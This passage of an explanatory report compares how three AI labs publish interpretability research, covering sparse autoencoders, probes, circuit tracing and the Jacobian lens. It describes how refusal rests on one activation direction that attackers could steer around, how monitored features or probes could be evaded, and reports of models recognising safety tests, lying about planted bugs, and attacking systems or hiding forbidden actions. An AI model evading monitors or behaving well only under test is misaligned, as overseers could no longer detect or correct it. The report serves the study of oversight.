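# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish interpretability research

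## What an interpretability release contains and why a lab might hold part of it back

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining the numbers it computes between input and output, whereas most testing only compares inputs with outputs. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (the Gemini models), are among the companies that build the most capable models, and all three have interpretability teams that publish papers on their findings. They differ in what they release alongside the papers, and each keeps some of its work inside the company. To judge why, a reader needs to know what a lab could release and what an outsider could do with it.

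### Weights, activations and features

A language model is a calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same whatever text it processes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The weights of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's early GPT-2, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, are free for anyone to download. Only the developer holds the weights of a closed model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, and the public can do little more than send it text and read the replies.

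Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. The model works through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Outsiders cannot see a closed model's activations because computing them requires the weights.

A single number in that list rarely means anything on its own, and the same number may be high for several unrelated subjects. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears to stand for one concept.

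### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of what the three labs have published rests on one tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a sparse code, z, which has one entry per feature and is nearly all zeros. Its decoder stores one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the matching entry in the code and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of the original, x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines, which in slightly simpler letters are:

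z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the code's entries multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ increases the penalty on every active feature.

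In a toy model with two activations, a dictionary might have three features: French text, with direction (1, 0); legal language, with direction (0, 1); and recipes, with direction (−0.6, 0.8). A French letter with a faint legal tone might produce x = (3, 0.4). If b is zero, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 3, 0.4 and −1.48. If the offset c is also zero, ReLU sets only the negative number to zero, and the code is (3, 0.4, 0). If c is −0.5 for every feature, the legal signal also falls below zero, and the code is (2.5, 0, 0).

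| Code z | Copy x̂ | Squared error | Sum of code | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.4, 0) | (3, 0.4) | 0 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 3.40 |
| (2.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 0.41 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.91 |

Training favours the exact copy with two active features under the small λ and the simpler code under the large one, even though the simpler code loses the legal tone and reduces the French feature from 3 to 2.5. This reduction, called shrinkage, is one reason Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, dropped the penalty and had the encoder keep only the k largest entries. With k = 1, the toy code becomes (3, 0, 0), which still loses the faint legal tone but keeps the French feature at 3.

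Real dictionaries are far larger, and their copies are still imperfect. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's copies, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A low loss is also not enough, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every input would copy the activations perfectly without explaining anything.

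Training also leaves the features without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or another model guesses what those texts share, but the guess can mislead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

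The labs use SAEs and transcoders throughout their work. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a model component's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. The transcoder therefore imitates the component's computation, which lets researchers link features across layers and trace how one leads to another.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Its maker must know in advance what to look for and supply labelled examples. The simplest design multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of numbers, averages the results over the text and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's use of probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes the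 activations anyway, the paper's best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model check each request, and they are about as accurate. Google now runs such probes in the public version of Gemini.

### What a full release could contain

An interpretability release includes at least a paper. It may also include artefacts: code, the weights of an SAE or probe, data, or an interactive viewer for browsing features and example texts.

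| Item | What an outsider can do with it | Use without the studied model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the paper | Judge the argument, try the method on another model | Full |
| Code | Train the same kind of SAE or probe, look for errors | Full, on other models |
| SAE or transcoder weights | Find features in new texts, turn them up or down, test the lab's labels | Very little: one can compare the directions with each other |
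| Probe weights | Score new prompts, count false alarms, search for prompts that slip through | Almost none |
| Weights of the studied model | Compute activations for any text, intervene, train new SAEs | Not applicable |
| Stored activations | Train new SAEs or probes on them, check the quality of the copy | Good, but with no new texts and no interventions |
| Example texts for each feature | See whether the label fits | Good, within the lab's selection |
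| Training details | Repeat the training, estimate its cost, spot unfair comparisons | Partial |
| Negative results | Avoid a dead end, correct the impression that successes leave | Full |

The last column explains much of the difference between research on open and closed models. Outsiders cannot use an SAE to study a closed model because they lack access to the model's internal activations. The SAE's weights would tell them little beyond some information about the model itself, such as its size. With an open-weight model, outsiders can run the SAE on the model's activations, which is why Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, has so many users.

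A reader who wants to check a claim about one particular feature needs the lab's own SAE weights. Anyone with the code and the studied model could train the SAE again, but they would get a different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

Outsiders use such weights when they can get them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses ready-made transcoders for Gemma, Llama (Meta's open-weight family) and Qwen. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a published set for Qwen, with 163,840 features in each transcoder. Even when an artefact can be downloaded, its licence may limit what others can do with it. The first paper lists licences that differ for each model, transcoder and dataset, and for one set of transcoders the researchers relied on the author's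 personal permission.

### Reasons for holding things back

Each lab has some form of publication review, the internal process that decides whether, when and in what form staff may publish. The two reasons a reviewer might say no that matter most here are hazard, which is harm that publication could cause outside the lab, and commercial confidentiality, which means holding back information because it would help competitors or hurt the lab's business.

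A release can be hazardous in three ways. The most obvious is that it could help people misuse a model. Barez and colleagues point out that methods for correcting a fact inside a model can plant a false one just as easily, and that a steering vector, a direction added to the activations to push behaviour one way, can induce harmful behaviour as well as suppress it. Both techniques need access to the model's internals, so the danger is greatest for open-weight models. For a closed model, it depends largely on someone stealing the weights. The size of the model matters too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) released its SAEs with a statement that dictionaries for small and medium-sized models had "no demonstrated dual-use risk", though this is the researchers' assessment of their own work.

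Publication can also help people defeat safeguards. Sharkey and colleagues describe how one group found that refusal of harmful requests in chat models depends on a single direction in the models' activations. To test the models, another group then searched for prompts that keep the activations away from that direction. An attacker could run the same search. If a lab monitors certain features and the list becomes public, attackers can also look for wordings that don't activate those features.

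The remaining hazard, if one thinks that AI capabilities are already outrunning safety, is that they will advance faster. Understanding a model could show developers which parts of its computation to skip or which training data to add. There is some evidence that this happens. The online essay *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces two new language model designs, H3 and Hyena, partly to earlier research on induction heads, mechanisms that help models pick up patterns from their input text. Its author doubted that the two designs would speed up AI much, but became more worried about publishing.

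Researchers disagree about how much weight this deserves. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that publishing clearly helps safety on balance, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Another replied that the research looks harmless only because it is still weak, and that tools good enough to make models safe would also make them stronger. A further argument was that interpretability software improves when thousands of people use it and complain, so secrecy does more harm there than it would for a single theoretical insight. Barez and colleagues want researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it, and to give developers time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. They reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability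 research in general, because openness lets others find mistakes.

A lab may withhold information for commercial reasons even if publishing it would not harm the public. Examples are a model's size, its training data, or a technique that makes monitoring cheaper. Sharkey and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, observe that companies publish more selectively than universities and often have financial conflicts of interest. One way to separate commercial reasons from safety reasons is to imagine a different audience. A lab would still have grounds to hide a method for switching off refusals if it had no competitors, and to hide its costs if all its readers meant well. The test works badly for discoveries that speed up capabilities, because publishing them is dangerous and withholding them is also commercially valuable.

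A lab can have both security and commercial reasons to withhold even a small technical detail. Kramár and colleagues give formulas for their probes, but in describing the setup they say only that the probes read a layer "from the middle of the model". An attacker who knew the exact layer would know at what point in the computation a malicious prompt has to look innocent. A competitor could skip some searching and might get a hint of how many layers Gemini has. Neither gain is large, since the attacker still lacks Gemini's weights and the competitor's model may behave differently. Kramár and colleagues may simply have thought readers didn't need the number.

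Several more ordinary reasons can produce the same silence:

- Privacy: some of the data behind the Gemini probes is real user traffic, from which Google had removed personal information.
- Copyright: the example texts for a feature may reproduce passages that belong to someone else.
- Cost: training one kind of transcoder that spans all the layers of a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and preparing the result for strangers takes staff time on top.
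- Reputation: a lab may not want to advertise a method that failed or an ugly finding about its product.
- Unfinished work: Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often presented hypotheses as conclusions, so a delay for further checks may be a service to readers.

Reputation deserves more suspicion than the other reasons for withholding results, because it skews the public record toward successes. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. Sharkey and colleagues call that false. Such claims are easier to believe when most published results are successes.

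To work out why labs actually hold work back, outsiders can use the published record, technical analysis of what a further release would reveal, the labs' stated rules, accounts from staff and journalists, counts of papers, and comparisons between items that a lab released and similar ones that it kept. The main gap in all of this evidence is that outsiders cannot see the unpublished work, so they cannot know how much of it exists or tell a paper that reviewers blocked from one that nobody wrote.

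## The published record of Anthropic: the Transformer Circuits thread

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes most of its research on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and a circuit is a group of its parts that performs a recognisable step. The name comes from an older series in the online journal Distill, in which researchers analysed vision models part by part. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took the same approach to language models, beginning with transformers of two layers or fewer. They found that induction heads, which copy patterns, develop only in models with at least two layers of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.

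### A website in place of a journal

The thread carries long papers with interactive figures, shorter notes, and batches of informal results called Circuits Updates. At the start of these batches, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. This request was already in the January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and was unchanged in October 2026. The team adds that some points are too minor ever to become a paper. The format therefore publishes small findings and doubts that would otherwise stay in the team's notes.

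RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the site's feed, lists the entries up to 6 July 2026. Adding later posts from August, October and December gives these totals:

| Year | All entries | Circuits Updates | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2024 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 2025 | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026, to early December | at least 9 | at least 3 | at least 6 |

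The 2025 total includes two posts from Anthropic's separate alignment blog. The informal updates have become sparser since 2024, when the July batch alone had five notes. The three known batches from 2026 have one note each, and two of those notes come from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers working on projects with Anthropic staff.

Fewer entries do not necessarily mean less research or stricter review, because a long paper takes far more work than a note and the team also publishes elsewhere. The count also depends on which list is used. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 35 interpretability posts, while the thread has had at least 57 entries since 2021.

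Research goes on the site without a journal editor's approval. Colleagues do the first round of checking, and two short notes in *Circuits Updates*, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) and by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), each credit a team member as editor. Anthropic also screens research for information that would be dangerous to publish.

The largest paper of 2026 received much more outside scrutiny. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compare part of Claude's processing with a theory of human consciousness. They thank 23 people, mostly philosophers, neuroscientists and researchers at other AI organisations, for comments on earlier versions. Anthropic then published three invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache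 and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with the team while it was still revising the paper. In the first draft of their response, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters awareness in the brain. The team ran new analyses and found that an ambiguous input stays ambiguous in the early layers, then abruptly settles on one reading.

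Comments like these changed the paper. But Anthropic chose the commentators and could have published the paper regardless of what they wrote, and none of them could independently rerun the experiments on Claude. Neel Nanda, a lead author of the thread's first paper who now heads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His result supports the method and makes the claims about Claude more plausible, but it doesn't test them directly.

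### From dictionaries to circuits

The thread's best-known early papers applied sparse autoencoders, first to a toy model and then to a commercial one. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on its activations and closely examined one with 4,096 features. Many features had a clear subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, whereas single neurons responded to a mix of unrelated inputs. The team put an interactive browser of the features online.

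Templeton, Conerly and colleagues showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that this could work on a commercial model, which had been an open question. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

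The same paper reports that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a test on ten million tokens. The researchers also thought a complete dictionary might need far more features than they could practically train. Anthropic published a browser for a selection of the features but did not release the SAE weights. For one day it also let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up, so outsiders could try one intervention without access to the model's weights.

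To trace how one feature leads to another, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. Their method has roughly four steps:

1. Train the transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
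2. Put the transcoder in their place. On a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original about half the time.
3. For a single prompt, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and hold the attention pattern fixed. The effect of one feature on another then becomes a matter of multiplication and addition.
4. Draw the active features and their effects as a network, called an attribution graph, and remove the weak links.

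A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with Californian ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the middle step. The paper also studied addition. Haiku estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another, but when asked how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

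"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases are the successes. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. In July 2025, the team partly filled that gap with a note that explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

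Later entries qualify earlier ones, which is a strength of the thread. *Circuit Tracing* reported that many of the links between Haiku's features went unused across millions of tokens, and suggested that they were accidental by-products of superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, concede that the team made this suggestion "without further evidence", and test it in a one-layer transformer. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, re-examined an attention head that the team had described as tracking the width of a line of text, and found that it did several different things across a full range of texts. They concluded that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour in general.

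### Explanations in ordinary language

SAE features need labels, which can easily mislead, as the BERT example in section 1 showed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the labelling step by having a language model write the explanation.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, uses only that description to try to reconstruct the activation. The text takes the place of an SAE's sparse code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both models together by reinforcement learning, and according to Anthropic, the reward is higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The descriptions were of little use at first but became more informative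 during training, even though the reward does not depend on whether a person would find them helpful.

The score doesn't measure whether a description is true, either. The reconstructor might recover the right numbers from a description that contains an invented detail. Gurnee's team lists such confabulation, along with high cost, as a drawback of every method that produces free text. A plausible sentence about Claude's inner state is therefore a hypothesis that needs further testing.

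Anthropic has used the technique in the safety tests it runs before releasing a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an outside summary, highlights a result in which the descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a safety test when its replies gave no sign of it. Detecting such suspicions would be very important, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test it recognises and still behave badly in ordinary use. The summary also links to public code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore the internals of language models.

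### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

The July 2026 paper uses a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which reads an activation as a ranked list of words. The idea is to ask which words a given activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues make a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token t, and calculate how the last layer changes at that token and at every later one, t′. A table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

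J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last step, which turns the numbers of the final layer into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for converting them into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. In a single text, an activation may promote a word only because of something particular to that sentence, so averaging across texts isolates the general tendency to produce the word. Each word also gets its own direction in the activations, so researchers can add, remove or swap concepts.

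In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and Claude answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the activation's soccer and rugby coordinates, so that an activation measuring 5 on soccer and 1 on rugby would now measure 1 on soccer and 5 on rugby. With everything else unchanged, Claude answered "Rugby".

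The lens is built from effects on the output, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers acknowledge this and designed a stricter test. They split the activation pattern for a concept into a part made of at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. They adjusted both parts to equal strength and used each to swap one concept for another.

| Pattern used for the swap | New concept among the model's top five answers |
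|---|---|
| The lens direction itself | 88% of trials |
| Lens part of the concept's activation pattern | 59% |
| Everything else in that pattern | 5% |

When the researchers also prevented the rest of the activation from re-creating the concept in lens directions further on, the effect of that part fell to zero. The small part of the activation that the lens can read seems to control what Claude can report.

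Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. They compare it to the brain's global workspace, which in theory makes a little information available to many processes at once while the rest of the brain's work goes on unnoticed. The comparison is supported by evidence that the J-space is involved in more than answering questions about itself. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. In another test, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. When asked about the passage, Claude said it was in French and named the franc as the country's old currency. When asked only to continue the passage, Claude kept writing in Spanish. Flexible reasoning apparently passes through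 the workspace, while routine prediction doesn't.

The team tested a practical use of this finding on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took ten thousand unfinished tasks, added a question inviting the model to reflect, and trained it only on good answers to that question. The evaluations never asked the model to reflect, but its average dishonesty score still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from zero to one, across 27 cases in which an agent had planted a bug and then had to report on its work. Suppressing 176 lens directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the score back to 0.22. On a second set of 100 role-play scenarios, training cut the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but suppressing the related words raised it only to 0.23, so they explain only part of the improvement there.

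The lens can only name concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text the model reads) comes out as two unconnected words. Its output is a list of words, which doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and the researchers can't make sense of a few later ones. The most important limitation for safety is that a bad habit practised often enough in training might run automatically and never enter the J-space. The researchers recommend the lens for flagging suspicious transcripts but don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

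They also leave out some facts about Claude. They report on 25 evenly spaced layers and renumber them from 0 to 100, so readers learn that the workspace begins a little over a third of the way up but not how many layers there are. The renumbering makes it easy to compare Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which may be the only reason for it, but it also hides a design detail that competitors might want to know. The phrase "the middle of the model" in Google DeepMind's probe paper has a similar effect. The ten thousand unfinished tasks came from the environments in which Anthropic trains its commercial models, so anyone repeating that experiment would probably have to use different tasks.

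### What outsiders receive for Claude and for open models

One hypothesis is that Anthropic publishes text and figures from its work on Claude, and releases usable artefacts from projects on open-weight models, usually led by Fellows. The circuit-tracing library fits this pattern well. Two months after the papers on Haiku, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced code for drawing attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, with a web interface on Neuronpedia. Fellows led the project with Decode Research.

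People outside Anthropic can use this library to trace a model's computation, change a feature and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with Haiku. The library's page on the Python software index PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, offers a tutorial that repeats some of the Haiku findings and runs on free online hardware. Other notebooks cover the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, later announced cross-layer transcoders for the same two models and a separate training library from the research group EleutherAI.

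The J++ lens of October 2026 also fits the hypothesis. Some of the text positions used in the original lens contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activations at each layer, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and learn a weight for each, which in practice mainly discards the bad clusters. They also adopt an improvement from the R-lens, a variant of the July method described on LessWrong. The new lens is still one table per layer and can directly replace the old one. Kola Ayonrinde led the work as a Fellows project, and the release includes code, the lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

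Other cases don't fit so neatly:

| Work | Model studied or supported | Released besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Browser for selected features, one-day public demonstration |
| *Circuit Tracing* and *Biology* (March 2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Interactive graphs for selected prompts |
| Circuit-tracing library (May 2025) | Open-weight models | Code, web interface |
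| HeadVis (May 2026) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 | Code, demonstration on Gemma 3 heads and some Haiku heads |
| Natural language autoencoders (May 2026) | Claude | Code, demonstration |
| Global workspace (July 2026) | Claude Sonnet, Haiku and Opus | Code, prompts, selected Claude readings, demonstration on open models |
| J++ lens (October 2026) | Qwen, in the demonstration | Code, lenses, demonstration |

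Anthropic staff have released code along with work on Claude, and Luger and colleagues let visitors explore some of Haiku's attention heads. So the hypothesis is too strong as it stands, but a narrower version holds across the table. The releases for Claude contain code or pre-computed results, and none of them includes an SAE, transcoder or lens that someone could apply to new Claude activations.

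The choice of model matters more than whether Fellows took part. Anthropic's own staff prepared the workspace code without a Fellows project, and its public demonstration runs on open models. Fellows may work on open models more often.

The split makes practical sense, because a dictionary for Claude is of little use without Claude's activations. Natural language autoencoders are even harder to share. Anthropic made its verbalizer by training Claude itself to describe activations, so releasing it would mean releasing a version of Claude. The J-lens shows how much the team can share without releasing a model. On Sonnet 4.5 it outperformed two older lenses even when averaged over as few as ten texts, so a small group should be able to use the public code to build a useful lens for an open model very quickly.

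Outside researchers still can't test whether Claude behaves as the team reports. Anthropic could make that possible without releasing Claude's weights, for example by letting selected researchers run experiments on its servers. The one-day Golden Gate Claude demonstration was a very small step in that direction.

### From papers to system cards and incident reports

On 3 December 2026 the team announced a change of priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey describes the old goal as explaining fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is continuing some basic research, including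 work on how the effects of training carry over to new situations.

One reason is that models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, overseers have more need to examine its activations. The other reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing internally at the time, and interpretability is the obvious way to find out.

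This shift also changes where findings appear. The result about Mythos 5.2 is in the model's system card, the report on abilities and risks that a lab publishes with a new model. Anthropic also used the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to publish an earlier study by its interpretability team, which has no separate entry in the thread's feed. The study examined a problem that Neel Nanda described in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He recalled that the model had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, and that it had become much better at recognising tests. He praised the study as an influence on his own thinking.

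The incident reports are even less connected to the thread. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists the assessment of the cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 report on unintended actions under a different team's name. Counting only Transformer Circuits papers therefore underestimates how much interpretability work Anthropic makes public, and the error will probably grow. The new outlets suit readers who want to know whether a particular model is safe, but are less useful to researchers who want to repeat the work. Each incident report concerns one closed model in one unusual situation, and only Anthropic can examine what was happening inside it.

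## The published record of OpenAI: neuron explanations, sparse autoencoders and sparse models

OpenAI has published its interpretability research as a handful of large papers, most with their own announcement and code, and since December 2025 also as short blog posts. It has no equivalent of the Transformer Circuits Thread. How much it releases depends mainly on which model the researchers studied. It has released nearly everything for GPT-2 and for small models built purely for research. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are commercial products, it has released descriptions and example texts but no sparse autoencoder weights.

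### Using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

A neuron in a language model is a single unit in one of its MLP layers. In early 2023, researchers still explained neurons mostly by hand, reading the texts on which each was most active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried giving the job to GPT-4. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model whose weights OpenAI had made public in 2019. The method, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* outlined at the time, has three steps:

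1. Run 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record how active the neuron is at every token. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest peaks and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Give a model only that explanation and some text, and have it predict how active the neuron will be at each token. The researchers call this simulating the neuron.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially the correlation between the two, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the explanation was no help.

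One neuron OpenAI found shows how a wrong explanation can score well. It was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. Suppose the test text is "Please don't stop the music", with one token per word. The neuron's activations are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the explanation "the word stop" predicts exactly those values, so the correlation is 1. Now add "The bus stop was empty", where the neuron stays at zero but the explanation predicts another 10. The correlation over all ten words drops to 0.67. Texts chosen because the neuron is active contain few such counterexamples, so explanations that are too broad get inflated scores on them.

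Even with this bias, the explanations for the vast majority of the 307,200 neurons scored poorly, according to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

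OpenAI published these failures in full, releasing GPT-4's explanation and score for every neuron, a viewer for browsing them, and code for repeating the process with models on its paid service. Since GPT-2's weights were already public, anyone could check an explanation against the neuron itself. Only GPT-4 was closed, and other researchers soon found substitutes. EleutherAI later built an open pipeline and estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, versus roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

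### From neurons to features

Many of the poor scores probably came from neurons with several unrelated meanings, the problem sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to solve. OpenAI's researchers began training SAEs on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023) hosts a first set of SAEs from December 2023.

In March 2024 Dan Mossing, Steven Bills and other OpenAI researchers released the Transformer Debugger, an interactive tool for investigating why a small model predicted one next token over another. It combines SAE features with GPT-4's automatic explanations, and lets users switch off a neuron, attention head or feature to see whether the prediction changes. The release included the code and the texts that most activate each component of GPT-2 small.

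Gao and colleagues later borrowed its method for finding relevant features. They wrote a prompt, picked one next token to explain and another to compare it with, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the difference. On GPT-2 small, this quickly found a feature for profanity. When they forced the feature to negative values, the model swore much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

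### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to make SAEs work on much larger models. Their top-k rule removed the need to tune a penalty. Another obstacle was dead features, which stop responding to any input during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of their tests. To prevent this, they started each feature's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and added a small training term that uses dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In the largest SAE, with 16 million features on GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

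They also worked out how the copying error depends on the size of the dictionary, n, and the number of active features, k. An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. For GPT-4 their fitted formula is:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active features, this gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and 0.30 for one of 16 million. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second doesn't contain n, so even an infinitely large dictionary would leave an error of about 0.20. The researchers don't fully understand why, but they suspect that some of the activations' content has little structure for a dictionary to capture.

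How good the 16-million-feature GPT-4 SAE looks depends heavily on the measure. An older measure compares the damage done by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's copy to the damage done by setting them to zero. For example, if a model's prediction loss is 2.00 normally, 12.00 with zeros and 2.18 with the copy, the copy avoids 9.82 of 10 points of damage, or 98.2%. The GPT-4 SAE also scored 98.2%. But setting activations to zero damages the model so much that almost any replacement would score well. The SAE looks much less impressive in the comparison given in section 1, with a model trained on a tenth of the computing power. Gao and colleagues put the 98.2% in a footnote and that comparison in the main text.

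The features also varied in quality. Some responded to one concept in several languages or to algebraic rings, a topic in advanced mathematics, while others had no clear pattern. OpenAI estimated in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

### The split between GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI released the results for the two models very differently:

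| | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
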